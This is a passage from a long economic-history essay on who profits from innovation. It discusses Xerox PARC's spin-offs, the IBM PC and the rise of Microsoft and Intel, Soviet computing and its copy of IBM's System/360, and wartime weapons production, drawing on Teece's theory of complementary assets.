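| LiveWorks (1992) | Electronic whiteboards | Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox itself was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, less than either 3Com or Adobe. Share prices were still close to their dot-com peak, however, so the comparison favors young technology companies.

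Adobe is the closest comparison because it had much the same technology as Xerox. PARC had developed Interpress, a language for describing pages to a printer. Two of its developers, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, wanted Xerox to publish it as a standard that any manufacturer could use. The head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After arguing for more than a year, Warnock and Geschke left and founded Adobe, where they developed a similar language, PostScript. PostScript became the standard for printers and computers from many companies, while Interpress remained a component of Xerox's own systems. The division head may have been right about Xerox, which earned its money by selling whole systems and might never have profited from an open standard.

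Metaphor's founders also came from PARC and kept Xerox's approach of building the hardware, writing the software and selling both through their own staff. Co-founder David Liddle told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that they had no choice in 1982, because there were no standards to build on and shops could not have sold such a product. Adobe faced similar conditions a year later and did not follow Xerox's approach, though its product was easier to separate from the hardware.

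Xerox's sales force did not hinder Documentum, which sold software to big organisations with large flows of documents, such as firms reporting drug trials to regulators. The software ran on equipment these customers already had. Xerox owned more than 30% of Documentum when it went public and made a large profit. LiveWorks used the same sales force without success, but its whiteboards were also costly to make, and its managers had started selling them before working out how to make money from them.

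Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six spin-offs for variety and do not present them as typical. They also caution that it is circular to call a business model good merely because the company succeeded. Some spin-offs tried new models and failed.

### Whether Xerox fumbled the future

In the popular account, Xerox invented modern computing but failed to capitalize on it. The phrase "fumbling the future" comes from the title of a 1988 book about Xerox by Smith and Alexander. Steve Jobs of Apple said in 1996 that Xerox "could have owned the entire computer industry". Business schools also teach the story. Columbia Business School's case *A Walk in the PARC* asks students what missteps the company made.

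Those who defend Xerox point first to the company's troubles. MIT Technology Review's *Unbottled Lightning* (1999) draws on Hiltzik's book to describe a "lost decade" in which a key copier patent expired, IBM and Japanese manufacturers took customers, and the purchase of Scientific Data Systems proved an expensive mistake. American competition regulators also forced Xerox to license its copier patents. Alan Kay, one of PARC's best-known researchers, recalled that when the laboratory wanted to replace its Altos with machines ten times faster, "there was no capital". Xerox was still very large, but it had less to spare for a new industry than its size suggests.

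In *We Need To Rethink The Myth Of Macintosh And Xerox PARC*, Satell (2024) adds that no company could have pursued everything PARC invented. He compares the laboratory to a share portfolio, which investors judge by its total return rather than by the shares they missed. The laser printer alone paid for PARC many times over. Xerox also made a modest profit on Apple shares, which it had bought cheaply before Jobs and his engineers toured the laboratory in December 1979. Satell quotes Chesbrough's view that the spin-offs were "more like ugly ducklings than elegant swans" when they left, so nobody could have foreseen their success.

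The founders' original plans support Chesbrough on this point. Adobe meant to sell a complete publishing system, including printers. When Jobs asked for only the software, Warnock and Geschke at first refused. SynOptics set out to build optical fibre networks, then found that they could run fast enough over copper wires that IBM's customers had already installed. If the people who knew the technology best could not tell where the money would come from, Xerox's managers could hardly have put a value on it.

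The defence works less well for the personal computer itself. Small companies were already selling personal computers in the late 1970s. Larry Tesler, a PARC researcher who joined Apple in 1980, recalled seeing "personal computers happening without us". The profits from the laser printer bear on whether PARC was worth what it cost, but they do not show that Xerox handled the computer well. Xconomy's *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker, Claiming Old Apple Legend Misses Point* reports that even three PARC staff members who replied to a *New Yorker* article retelling the legend in 2011 accepted it as basically true.

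### Young companies without large assets

Apple, 3Com and Adobe were all young companies, without factories or a sales force comparable to Xerox's. Their success counts against the simplest form of Teece's theory, in which the firm with the most complementary assets wins. It fits his full argument better, in which complementary assets matter little before a dominant design emerges. Personal computing did not yet have one when 3Com started in 1979 or when Xerox launched the Star.

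The spin-offs also needed complementary assets, but they relied on those of other companies. Robert Metcalfe, who had helped invent Ethernet at PARC, licensed Xerox's four Ethernet patents for $1,000. Xerox agreed because it used many Digital Equipment computers and wanted that company to adopt the network. Metcalfe first expected his company, 3Com, to need its own sales force, as most computer companies did. He and his wife had meanwhile compiled a directory of companies that sold local networks, and hundreds of people bought it. Through the directory he learned how many independent resellers there were, and 3Com sold through them. Adobe similarly relied on the factories and customers of companies such as Apple and Hewlett-Packard, which benefited from having Adobe's software in their printers.

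A large sales operation may have held back one of 3Com's competitors. Ungermann-Bass led the early market for Ethernet equipment, selling directly and through specialist resellers to scientists and engineers who used minicomputers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that this success tied it to a way of selling that did not suit personal computers. 3Com was smaller and had limited its commitment to the minicomputer market, so it was freer to change markets when IBM's personal computer created a bigger one.

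There is some evidence that people could judge beforehand, not just in hindsight, whether an invention fit Xerox's complements. In the early 1970s George White, a Xerox manager in Rochester, urged Goldman to take Starkweather to Palo Alto. Goldman recalled in IEEE Spectrum that White called the laser printer an ideal concept for Xerox because it used a Xerox machine. White also predicted that nobody in Rochester would listen.

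## The IBM PC and the loss of control to Microsoft and Intel

IBM, then the world's largest computer company, entered the personal computer business in August 1981 with a machine that was plainer than Xerox's Star but sold far better. Teece contrasted EMI's scanner with the IBM PC, which he saw as a follower's product of ordinary design that won because of its complementary assets. In 1987 he wrote that IBM "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple". IBM did overtake Apple, but it then lost control of the PC's design, later lost its lead in sales, and left the business in 2005. Two of its suppliers, Microsoft and Intel, gained the strongest positions in the industry.

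### What IBM had in 1981

*The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) credits IBM's 40% share of the world computer market in 1980 mainly to its full range of products and its unmatched sales and service departments. But IBM had no successful small computer. In July 1980 Bill Lowe, an IBM executive in Boca Raton, Florida, told senior management that the company was culturally incapable of producing one. An internal study had found that the parts alone, bought through IBM's normal channels, would cost more than the finished computer could sell for. The chief executive, Frank Cary, responded by setting up a separate unit and giving it about a year to bring a machine to market.

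Teece thought IBM's name was perhaps its greatest cospecialised asset. Because of it, customers expected proper marketing and service, shops were willing to stock the machine, and programmers expected its operating system to become a standard. IBM estimated that by mid-1983 PC owners could choose from at least 3,000 programs and accessories. Outside companies had produced most of them without a contract with IBM. The Computer History Museum adds that IBM had loyal business customers, who bought PCs in quantity. IBM could also afford a huge advertising campaign. Its sales force mattered less at first because the new PC unit relied on independent retailers such as ComputerLand. Other IBM executives complained that the unit was not working with their salespeople.

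Teece counted more than 500,000 PCs shipped by the end of 1984. The true number was probably much higher, because *The IBM PC, Part 1* puts sales at one million after three years. In 1983 IBM had an estimated 26% of the market for personal computers costing over $1,000, compared with Apple's 21%, according to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026).

Teece somewhat understated the PC's technical merits. Most personal computers could use only 64 kilobytes of memory at a time, while the PC's design allowed for a megabyte, of which programs could use 640 kilobytes. Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet released for the PC in 1983, used the extra memory, and many businesses bought the computer to run it.

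Other companies with large complementary assets failed in the same market. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading maker of medium-sized computers, insisted on making almost every part of its main personal computer itself, including the floppy disks. It also ran three competing projects and announced the results nine months after IBM's launch. DEC's machines cost more than the PC and lacked the word processors and spreadsheets that people wanted. The company recovered almost none of the $900 million it spent. IBM avoided DEC's delay by buying most of the PC's parts, but this also made the PC easy to copy.

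### Parts that anyone could buy

IBM bought disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and the processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions, from Intel. It also needed an operating system, the basic software on which other programs run. Its first choice was CP/M, the usual system for business machines, but talks with its owner, Digital Research, went badly. So IBM turned to Microsoft, a small company already supplying it with programming languages.

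Microsoft did not have an operating system either. It licensed one called 86-DOS from Seattle Computer Products, without revealing that IBM was the customer, and in July 1981 bought all the rights for $50,000. IBM's licence to sell the software as PC-DOS was not exclusive, so Microsoft could also sell it to other manufacturers as MS-DOS. Microsoft had charged IBM a flat fee, whereas Digital Research wanted a royalty on every copy. When CP/M became available for the PC in 1982, it cost $240, six times as much as PC-DOS. The flat fee made DOS cheap for IBM's customers and meant Microsoft had to look to other manufacturers for growth.

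Teece warned that a supplier may become a competitor, but he did not criticise IBM's contract with Microsoft, which he cited as a way for IBM to get its computer out on time. Microsoft did not become a competitor in the usual sense, because it could supply every PC maker and had no need to make PCs itself. IBM bought 12% of Intel in 1982, but this minority stake did not stop Intel from selling processors to IBM's competitors.

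### Compatible machines

IBM published the PC's technical details to encourage other companies to make programs and accessories for it. The main obstacle to copying the whole computer was the BIOS, a small program stored in a chip that lets the operating system communicate with the hardware. IBM had written the BIOS and printed its code in a manual, but competitors could not simply copy that code. Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026) explains how Phoenix Technologies, a software company, created a replacement. One team wrote a specification of what the BIOS did, and a separate programmer wrote a new program from that specification.

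By March 1983 more than 20 computers were wholly or almost interchangeable with the PC. Compatibility soon mattered more to buyers than better hardware. In 1983 Tandy, which owned the Radio Shack stores, released a computer with a more powerful processor than IBM's, but it could not run every program written for the PC. A year later Tandy released a fully compatible one. *The IBM PC*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the practical test of compatibility was whether a machine could run Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator.

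Such tests made IBM's name less valuable. In 1981 many businesses chose IBM because they could not tell which competing designs would last. Once another company's computer ran the same programs, buying it carried much less of that risk. IBM's reputation had helped establish the standard, and its competitors now benefited from that standard without paying for it.

The ability to assemble PCs also stopped being scarce. Michael Dell, for example, started his company in a college dormitory room. By the late 1980s, specialist firms were making each of the PC's main parts in dozens of versions, and a person with a screwdriver could put a computer together in an hour. A manufacturer could order every part from a catalogue and add only its own brand name.

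### IBM tries to regain control

In 1986 Compaq, the largest maker of compatibles, stopped waiting for IBM to release a new machine to copy and put Intel's latest processor, the 386, into the existing PC design. *Newsweek* called this a "calculated risk" because customers might wait for IBM's version, but other manufacturers soon followed Compaq.

In 1987, IBM replaced its whole PC range with the Personal System/2, or PS/2. The new computers had a different internal connection for expansion cards, Micro Channel, which IBM had patented heavily and other manufacturers would have to pay to use. IBM also promoted a new operating system, OS/2, as the successor to DOS. A summary of the documentary *Triumph of the Nerds* describes both as ways to sell more of IBM's own hardware and hinder its competitors.

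Many people expected the plan to work. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft called the PS/2 "the computer architecture for the next decade", and an analyst at Gartner Group thought other manufacturers would have to match it to keep their corporate customers. Some of Compaq's directors apparently wanted to adopt Micro Channel, according to a recollection published by MacSurfer. Compaq's head, Rod Canion, refused, and the company worked on an open alternative with support from Intel and Dell.

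Other PC makers kept improving the older design, and customers kept buying it, so IBM's computers were now less compatible than its competitors'. IBM eventually returned to the industry's common hardware and to Microsoft's Windows, as Woodbury (2013) recounts. It had lost first place in PC sales by 1994.

IBM agreed in December 2004 to sell its PC business to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, and the sale closed in 2005. The Chip Letter's *The PC was never a true 'IBMer'* gives the price as $1.3 billion, while a history by Denton gives $1.75 billion. Lenovo later became the world's largest PC maker, but it too depended on suppliers for the operating system and processor.

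### How the bottleneck moved

In the earlier example of Ash and Birch, rented factories wiped out most of Ash's profit and buyers gained $3.5 million a year. Suppose every pump also needs a valve that only one company makes, at negligible cost. When factories are plentiful, a pump costs $65 to make and buyers will pay up to $100, so the valve maker can charge almost $35 for each valve and take nearly all of the $3.5 million. When Ash's large factory was scarce, the valve maker would have had to share the profit with Ash. It gains when factories become easy to rent, so it has good reason to help new pump makers get started.

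Microsoft and Intel were in the valve maker's position. A manufacturer could buy a substitute for IBM's BIOS and do without IBM's name, but it still needed an operating system and a processor that would run existing PC programs. The maker of a rival operating system had to make it run those programs too, or persuade their authors to rewrite them. Programmers preferred the system with the most buyers, which gave it more programs and so attracted more buyers. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. By 1991 Microsoft was making $140 million of profit in a single quarter.

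In his 2018 paper, Teece describes how profits on disk drives, circuit boards and final assembly almost disappeared, while the operating system and processor remained hard to imitate. He concludes that owning complementary assets is no longer the main way to protect profits in an industry built from interchangeable parts, a large change from his original advice to own the specialised assets. His basic prediction, that profits go to whoever controls the bottleneck, still fits the PC, but it would have been a mistake to assume that IBM's name and distribution would remain the bottleneck.

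### Conflict inside IBM

IBM's management of the PC may also have cost it control. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, point out that IBM built a PC business worth $4 billion, which would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent. They argue that IBM was well run and had the necessary skills, but that its PC and mainframe divisions had to share assets, above all the company's reputation, which the two markets required IBM to use in different ways. IBM first kept the PC unit separate and later brought it back into the main organisation. They argue that conflict with the mainframe divisions forced the PC business into strategic errors that cost IBM its control of the standard.

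On this account, IBM's name, which Teece considered its greatest asset, also caused trouble because the PC unit could not use it without involving the rest of the company. Internal conflict could help explain why IBM stopped leading the PC's development, but it is less likely to explain why Microsoft and Intel became so strong. Even a better-run PC division would have competed with manufacturers that could buy the same processor and operating system. The two explanations are compatible, since IBM might have got better terms from its suppliers if it had kept a larger share of the market.

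Teece acknowledged the compatibles in 1987 but thought they did not diminish the lesson of the PC, because IBM's return on its investment "must surely have been attractive". That is a reasonable defence of the claim that IBM made money on the product, but a much weaker defence of the word "irreversibly". The IBM-compatible PC did eclipse Apple's computers for many years, but most of the benefit went to companies other than IBM.

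### Theories of a moving bottleneck

Later work treats the bottleneck as something companies can try to move. Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, start from an industry's architecture, meaning how firms divide the work and who depends on whom. They argue that a company can gain an advantage by encouraging competition in the parts of the industry where it is not active, while remaining hard to replace in its own. It can then take a large share of the profit without owning the complementary assets. Microsoft's position fits this well, since every new PC manufacturer was a possible customer and put more pressure on IBM's prices.

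The PS/2 shows the limits of such a strategy. A company can design a new bottleneck, but other companies have to accept it, and by 1987 they had a good alternative. IBM had also deliberately given up much of its control. *Platform control during battles for market dominance* (den Hartigh, Ortt and colleagues, 2016) compares IBM with Apple between 1977 and 1986. It defines a platform as a product or technology on which other companies build their own. It finds that Apple, which entered first, kept central control of its platform, while IBM, the follower, left much more to its partners. It counts IBM's platform as the winner in 1986 because it measures the whole platform's market share. The openness that helped the platform win also made it easier for other manufacturers to take sales from IBM.

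Teece revised his theory in the same direction. In 2006 he gave more weight to network effects and to business ecosystems, the groups of companies whose products depend on one another. In 2018 he added that his original analysis had ignored time, and that different assets could be the bottleneck at different times. He also distinguished three kinds of competition in industries built on digital platforms. Platforms compete with each other, as Apple's phones do with Android phones. A platform's owner can compete with its own partners, as Microsoft did when it captured part of the web browser market. The partners also compete among themselves, as makers of mobile games do.

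Mobile phones are a second case of large complementary assets losing their value. In the early 2000s five manufacturers with strong technology and marketing sold 70% to 80% of the world's handsets, and Nokia alone still had about a third of the market in 2010. After Apple introduced the iPhone, the operating system and the programs available for it became more important than the handset. Google gave Android away to manufacturers and earned its money from advertising, while the manufacturers competed away most of their profits. In the United States, mobile operators had spent enormous sums on their networks, but none was a bottleneck because there were several national networks to choose from.

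The processor did not become a bottleneck in phones as it had in PCs. The British company ARM licensed its designs to many competing chip makers and kept its royalties fairly low. Intel, despite its strength in PCs, struggled to make chips that used little enough power. Nobody could have predicted who would profit from phones by assuming they would have the same bottlenecks as PCs.

Ownership of complementary assets can therefore predict power only while those assets remain scarce. IBM had real advantages in 1981, but competitors got around most of them within a few years. A forecast would have had to estimate how long that would take and identify what every competitor would still have to buy afterwards. People in the industry found this difficult even after the compatibles had arrived. In 1986, when manufacturers were struggling to get their products into shops, one industry participant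 quoted by Teece placed "the profit and the power" at the point of distribution.

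## Soviet computing

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union set out to copy IBM's System/360 family of large computers. Soviet engineers had built some of the world's first electronic computers and could follow IBM's design. Companies that later copied the IBM PC could order every part from a catalogue, but the Soviet Union had no such catalogue, and its factories could not yet mass-produce integrated circuits or make reliable printers and magnetic tape. Customers also had little help with installing, repairing or programming the machines.

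### How close the machines came

The Soviet Union started building computers only a little late. In 1949 Britain had a working stored-program computer, one that keeps its instructions in memory with its data. The United States had two in 1950, and Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had the MESM running in 1951. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, calls the MESM the first such machine in continental Europe. With the Strela in 1953, the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

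Lebedev's next computer, the BESM-1, was faster. The blogger vak (2024), in an unsourced history, puts its speed at 8,000 to 10,000 operations a second, compared with 2,000 for the Strela and about 1,000 for the UNIVAC I, a leading American machine of 1951. Goodman compares the BESM-1 to the first American supercomputer, the NORC, which came later and was more powerful.

The BESM-1 needed cathode-ray tubes for its memory, but the only ministry that made them was backing the Strela and refused to supply any. The team had to use mercury delay lines instead, which hurt the machine's performance, according to Hackaday's *A Look Back at the USSR Computer Industry* (2022). A Western company in the same position could have offered more money or looked for another supplier.

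The BESM-6, Lebedev's machine of the mid-1960s, performed more than a million operations a second. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. A state commission accepted it in 1967. The fastest computers in the world then came from the American company Control Data. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history, estimates that they were a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6, and that the BESM-6 could match an average IBM mainframe. Goodman rates the BESM-6 lower, ranking its processor with Control Data's 3600 and well below the CDC 6600, which dates from 1963–64. He adds that a slow, small memory and unreliable equipment for storage, input and output severely reduced what the machine could do.

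The best Soviet designs were roughly level with the best American ones for a few years in the early 1950s. By the late 1960s only one model's processor came close, and even that was behind an American machine several years older. The Soviet Union never had parity in printers, storage, software or factory output.

### Computers built and computers in use

The most detailed figures come from American intelligence, mainly the CIA reports *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) and *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* (1959). *A Tale of the Mirror World* adds a census of computers in use.

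| | Soviet Union | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers built, 1955–69 | 5,200 | 90,000 | 1 to 17 |
| Computers built, 1970 | 800 | 16,000 | 1 to 20 |
| Computers in use, January 1970 | 5,500 | 62,500 | 1 to 11 |
| Transistors made, 1958 | 4.5 million | 47 million | 1 to 10 |
| Value of semiconductor devices made, 1958 | $26.7 million | $228.7 million | 1 to 9 |

By 1969 Soviet computer output was less than 5% of American output in both value and number. The CIA pieced together its Soviet estimates from scattered production reports and known installations, and it may have missed many machines. It counted 200 computers of two related models, the M-20 and M-220, by 1970. Goodman thinks Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of them over about 15 years. If the CIA missed the other 2,800, the Soviet total for 1955–69 would rise to about 8,000, still less than a tenth of the American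 total.

The BESM-6 was especially scarce. The CIA counted 32 by the end of 1970, Goodman more than 150 by 1977, and *A Tale of the Mirror World* about 350 over two decades. According to the CIA's *The ERA* (1961), IBM alone built almost one 704 or 705 series computer a day in the late 1950s. At that rate, IBM could have made 32 in little more than a month.

Less well-supported figures appear online. Both vak and Hackaday put Soviet computer output in 1959 at $59 million and American output at about $1 billion, but vak names no source and Hackaday was summarising a video. The CIA's 1971 tables give a much lower figure for Soviet output in 1959, about 290 computers worth 22 million roubles. That is roughly $23 million at the rouble-dollar ratio in the 1959 semiconductor report, adjusted for the 1961 currency reform, which replaced ten old roubles with one new one. However, vak calls the $59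 million "cumulative", so it may cover several years.

For 1964, vak gives 200 million Soviet semiconductor devices and 1.36 billion American ones, again without a source. The CIA's report ends with a forecast for 1959 of 37.5 million Soviet devices and 169.5 million American ones. If the 1964 figures are right, the ratio of American to Soviet production had grown from about 4.5 to almost 7.

### From a good design to a useful machine

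In 1971 the CIA judged the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good", although at least a generation behind. It thought the worst problems were in mass production and in what it called the technology of mass utilisation, meaning training, installation, maintenance and software.

The Soviet Union lacked complementary assets even for individual components. In 1958 it made enough transistors for a moderate output of transistor equipment, but the CIA found almost no such equipment in production and no large-scale production of the other specialised parts that transistor circuits need. The CIA concluded that the electronics industry was using most of its transistors for training and prototypes.

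A research institute usually designed a computer, and a government committee then assigned it to a factory. The designers paid little attention to how the factory would make it in quantity. Western visitors found workers assembling computers in batches of about 20, doing much of the work by hand. No two Ural-2 computers were exactly alike, so a standard program would not run on all of them. Planners rewarded factory managers for meeting production targets, and managers relaxed quality standards to meet them. Factories had little reason to help customers after delivery.

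Printers, card readers and tape drives caused most breakdowns in Soviet computers. Some card readers jammed and crushed cards so often that they were out of use half the time. In the United States, IBM, Burroughs and NCR had sold office machines before computers, so they already had salesmen, repair staff and customers. Goodman points out that the Soviet Union had no comparable industry. Its first two computer factories had previously made poor-quality office machines.

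Users therefore repaired their own machines and improvised changes to the circuits, so two computers of the same model might no longer run the same programs. Each computer centre had to write most of its own software. Until the early 1970s programmers mostly wrote in machine language, the numerical codes that a processor executes directly, because Soviet computers had too little memory for the software that translates easier languages into these codes. Few people without technical training could use a computer. Of 1,220 installations known to the CIA in 1970, 49% were in scientific research organisations.

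The network effect of the PC market worked in reverse in the Soviet Union, where there were few programs to attract buyers and few buyers to attract programmers. V. K. Levin, an engineer who led early planning of the System/360 copy, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that hardly any organisation could name a concrete problem that urgently required a computer. As vak explains, a steel plant had to fill its quota and gained little from filling it more efficiently.

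During the 1950s, Soviet planners gave the computer industry only enough resources to meet the country's scientific and engineering needs. They didn't recognise the value of large numbers of computers for data processing until the early 1960s. The military could have demanded more, but Goodman infers that catching up with the West in computing was not one of its top priorities. He thinks the military could have had better transistor computers than the M-220 before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

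Ideology played a smaller part than people often suppose. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* describes how the Soviet press ridiculed American computing while the state secretly pursued computing for military use. Goodman calls it "something of a myth" that Stalin's government suppressed computing, though mathematical methods in economic planning did meet serious opposition.

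### The decision to copy IBM

IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible computers, in 1964. A customer that outgrew a small model could move its programs to a larger one without rewriting them. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union began producing its own compatible family, the Ural-10 series, at about the same time as IBM's announcement. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories made more than 1,000 of these, and describes them as difficult to program and poorly suited to data processing.

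In 1966 the national plan called for a new family of computers named Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". In January 1967 a commission of experts recommended that the designers copy a foreign model exactly, so that its software would run. The next month officials offered Levin leadership of the pilot project on condition that he finish within six months. Later that year, according to vak, the government ordered 28 new factories for the industry and set a target of 20,000 computers by 1975.

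The choice of IBM took longer. The British company ICL offered to share a similar design, but vak reports that this would have delayed the project by at least a year and a half. Levin says that the government considered licences from ICL and Germany's Siemens, but the foreign currency to buy them did not arrive in time. The government settled on the System/360 at the end of 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet scientific official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about five years earlier.

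Copying was meant to solve several problems. The Soviet Union could replace many incompatible models with two families, one for general use and one for industrial control. IBM had already shown that its design suited mass production, and it had the world's largest collection of programs. Levin argues that nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write comparable system software. IBM's documentation was also unusually easy to get, and many Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals.

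Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, officially called the Unified System, or ES. The first small batch of the ES-1020, a Soviet model, went back to the factory for redesign within two months. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* describes the whole programme as at least three years late. Six of the seven planned models were on show in Moscow in May 1973.

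The ES machines varied in how well they copied IBM's. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on the ES-1020, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). Most of the printers and storage devices were like IBM's of the mid-1960s, though Goodman considers them a major achievement because earlier Soviet equipment was so poor.

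*A Tale of the Mirror World* puts output at about 5,000 ES machines in the first five years, with annual output never exceeding a third of the target. That was nearly as many computers as the Soviet Union had built from 1955 to 1969. The copied design was not the only reason for the increase, since the government had also paid for new factories and its allies built some of the machines. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to widen, with the bloc's computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s.

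### Whether copying ruined Soviet computing

Critics say the decision destroyed a promising native industry. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that it crippled a whole branch of Soviet science by turning its engineers from original work to reverse-engineering. Mikhail Sulim, the official who had overseen the start of the project, later said of the two possible paths that "we chose the wrong one". According to vak, several prominent computer scientists resigned in protest and Lebedev tried to reverse the decision. By the 1980s, vak adds, Western computers had become harder to copy and the Soviet industry could no longer develop its own.

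Levin defends the choice by arguing that there was no coherent line of Soviet computers to save. Each factory director was attached to his own model, and Soviet designers had not combined their experience into a common plan. Levin also argues that a new Soviet design would have been largely theoretical, because the country had so little experience using computers or writing software for them.

Production of the BESM-6 offers some evidence for judging between them. Soviet industry had made only 32 by the end of 1970, a year after the final decision, and made the rest later. The decision therefore did not end production of the best native computer, which had been made at a rate of no more than ten a year. Work also continued on specialised military and scientific machines. A new native family would have depended on the same factories, tape drives and repair arrangements, so it probably would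 not have overcome the shortage of computers.

The critics have a better case on the long-term effects. A country that copies finished products starts years late each time, and its engineers get less practice designing anything new. The CIA similarly expected the gap to grow because the Soviet bloc had committed to staying compatible with IBM's designs. BESM-6 output cannot show what successors Lebedev's team might have built with the money and staff that went to ES.

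Copying also left the manufacturing problem unsolved. Western export controls, coordinated through a committee called COCOM, kept the Soviet Union from buying the equipment it needed to mass-produce integrated circuits. Soviet officials repeatedly tried to buy complete factories. In Teece's terms, IBM's written design was easy to copy, but the know-how to make its components was not, and rival states could refuse to sell that know-how.

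### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of national power around this kind of gap. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through its whole economy. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of national strength focus far too much on innovation capacity. A country can produce many inventions but spread them poorly, which Ding calls a diffusion deficit. He also sees this deficit in present-day China.

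Ding argues that a focus on the usual indicators (patents, scientific papers and research spending) made the Soviet Union look stronger after the Second World War than it was. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he cites a 1969 CIA assessment, which concluded that the average technology in use was below American and Western European levels in every major branch of Soviet industry. An excellent new plant or a single BESM-6 does little to raise that average. Outside computing, according to vak, buyers in 30 countries, including Japan, acquired the rights to a Soviet steel-casting method that the Soviet Union was slow to spread through its own industry.

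Ding's theory and Teece's overlap, since trained operators, repair services and shared software are complementary assets. Teece asks who profits from an innovation, whereas Ding asks how much the whole economy gains from it. The Soviet economy gained less from computers because so few organisations could use them well. The Soviet computer industry had no private owner of a bottleneck who took the profits.

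But computing is an imperfect example of strong invention and weak diffusion. Goodman finds almost no lasting Soviet contributions to computer technology, despite some imaginative theoretical work. Except in the first few years of computing, the Soviet Union lagged in both invention and diffusion, so weak diffusion cannot account for the whole gap. Not every Western observer made the mistake Ding describes, either. In 1959, two years after the first Sputnik, the CIA was already counting transistors and reporting that few were going into finished equipment.

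Another objection is that diffusion capacity may depend so much on politics that a low value describes the problem more than it explains it. Asia Policy's roundtable on Ding's book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), includes a review by Daniel Drezner titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Political choices affected how far computing spread in the Soviet Union. Soviet travel restrictions kept engineers from learning directly from foreign colleagues, and Western governments withheld factory equipment. The Soviet leadership also hoped that computers would improve central planning enough to make economic reform unnecessary. Diffusion capacity is still useful to measure, and analysts could have counted working computers and trained programmers before they knew how the Cold War would end.

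### Missiles and spacecraft

The shortage mattered less for some of the state's most important projects. One of the MESM's first tasks was to calculate 585 values for an artillery table, which took two and a half hours. Gunners could then use the results without a computer. Designing a nuclear weapon or working out a rocket's path also requires a lot of calculation in only a few places, so a government can give those places the best machines. The head of the Soviet nuclear programme, for example, asked for BESM computers when the Strela could not do the calculations his staff needed.

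A government can also tolerate waste that a business could not afford. The CIA reported in 1971 that Soviet scientists guarded against computer failures in critical work by keeping an amount of duplicate equipment that Western users would have considered excessive. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and landed spacecraft on Venus despite its shortage of computers.

But the space programme did suffer. Goodman says it ran on a "computing shoestring", which he considers one reason American achievements increasingly overshadowed it. *A Tale of the Mirror World* reports that some of the programme's staff blamed inferior computers for the failure to reach the Moon first, but suggests this was partly an excuse.

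Computers were a more serious constraint on weapons that needed fast calculation in battle. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, based on information from late 1984, the Soviet Union was about a decade behind in magnetic disk systems and had yet to produce a supercomputer, eight years after the first commercial one in the United States. The agency expected these gaps to limit Soviet ballistic missile defence and large command systems that had to process information as it arrived.

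## Weapons production in the Second World War and the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union, which later struggled to mass-produce computers, mass-produced tanks during the Second World War. In 1942, with an economy about two-thirds the size of Germany's, it built about four times as many tanks. Germany responded with better weapons. From 1943 its newest tanks outclassed existing Soviet models, and in 1944 it introduced a jet faster than any Allied fighter, but it lost the war. Quality mattered more than numbers with the atomic bomb, since one aircraft carrying it could do as much damage as hundreds carrying conventional bombs. But building the bomb during the war took enormous industrial resources.

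### What the factories made

The table shows output in thousands, using figures from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. Tanks include self-propelled guns. The 1941 figures cover only six months for the Soviet Union and one for the United States, because they start when each country entered the war.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanks** | | | | | |
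| Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Soviet Union | – | 4.8 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 29.0 |
| United States | – | 0.9 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| **Combat aircraft** | | | | | |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Soviet Union | – | 8.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| United States | – | 1.4 | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |

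From 1942 to 1944 the three Allies together made about five times as many tanks as Germany and more than four times as many combat aircraft, though they sent many of the aircraft to fight Japan.

Germany had started with a lead. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime planner in Washington, who valued every country's munitions at American prices. From 1935 to 1939 Germany acquired munitions worth as much as those of all its future opponents combined. In 1944 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together produced $69 billion worth, and Germany produced $17 billion.

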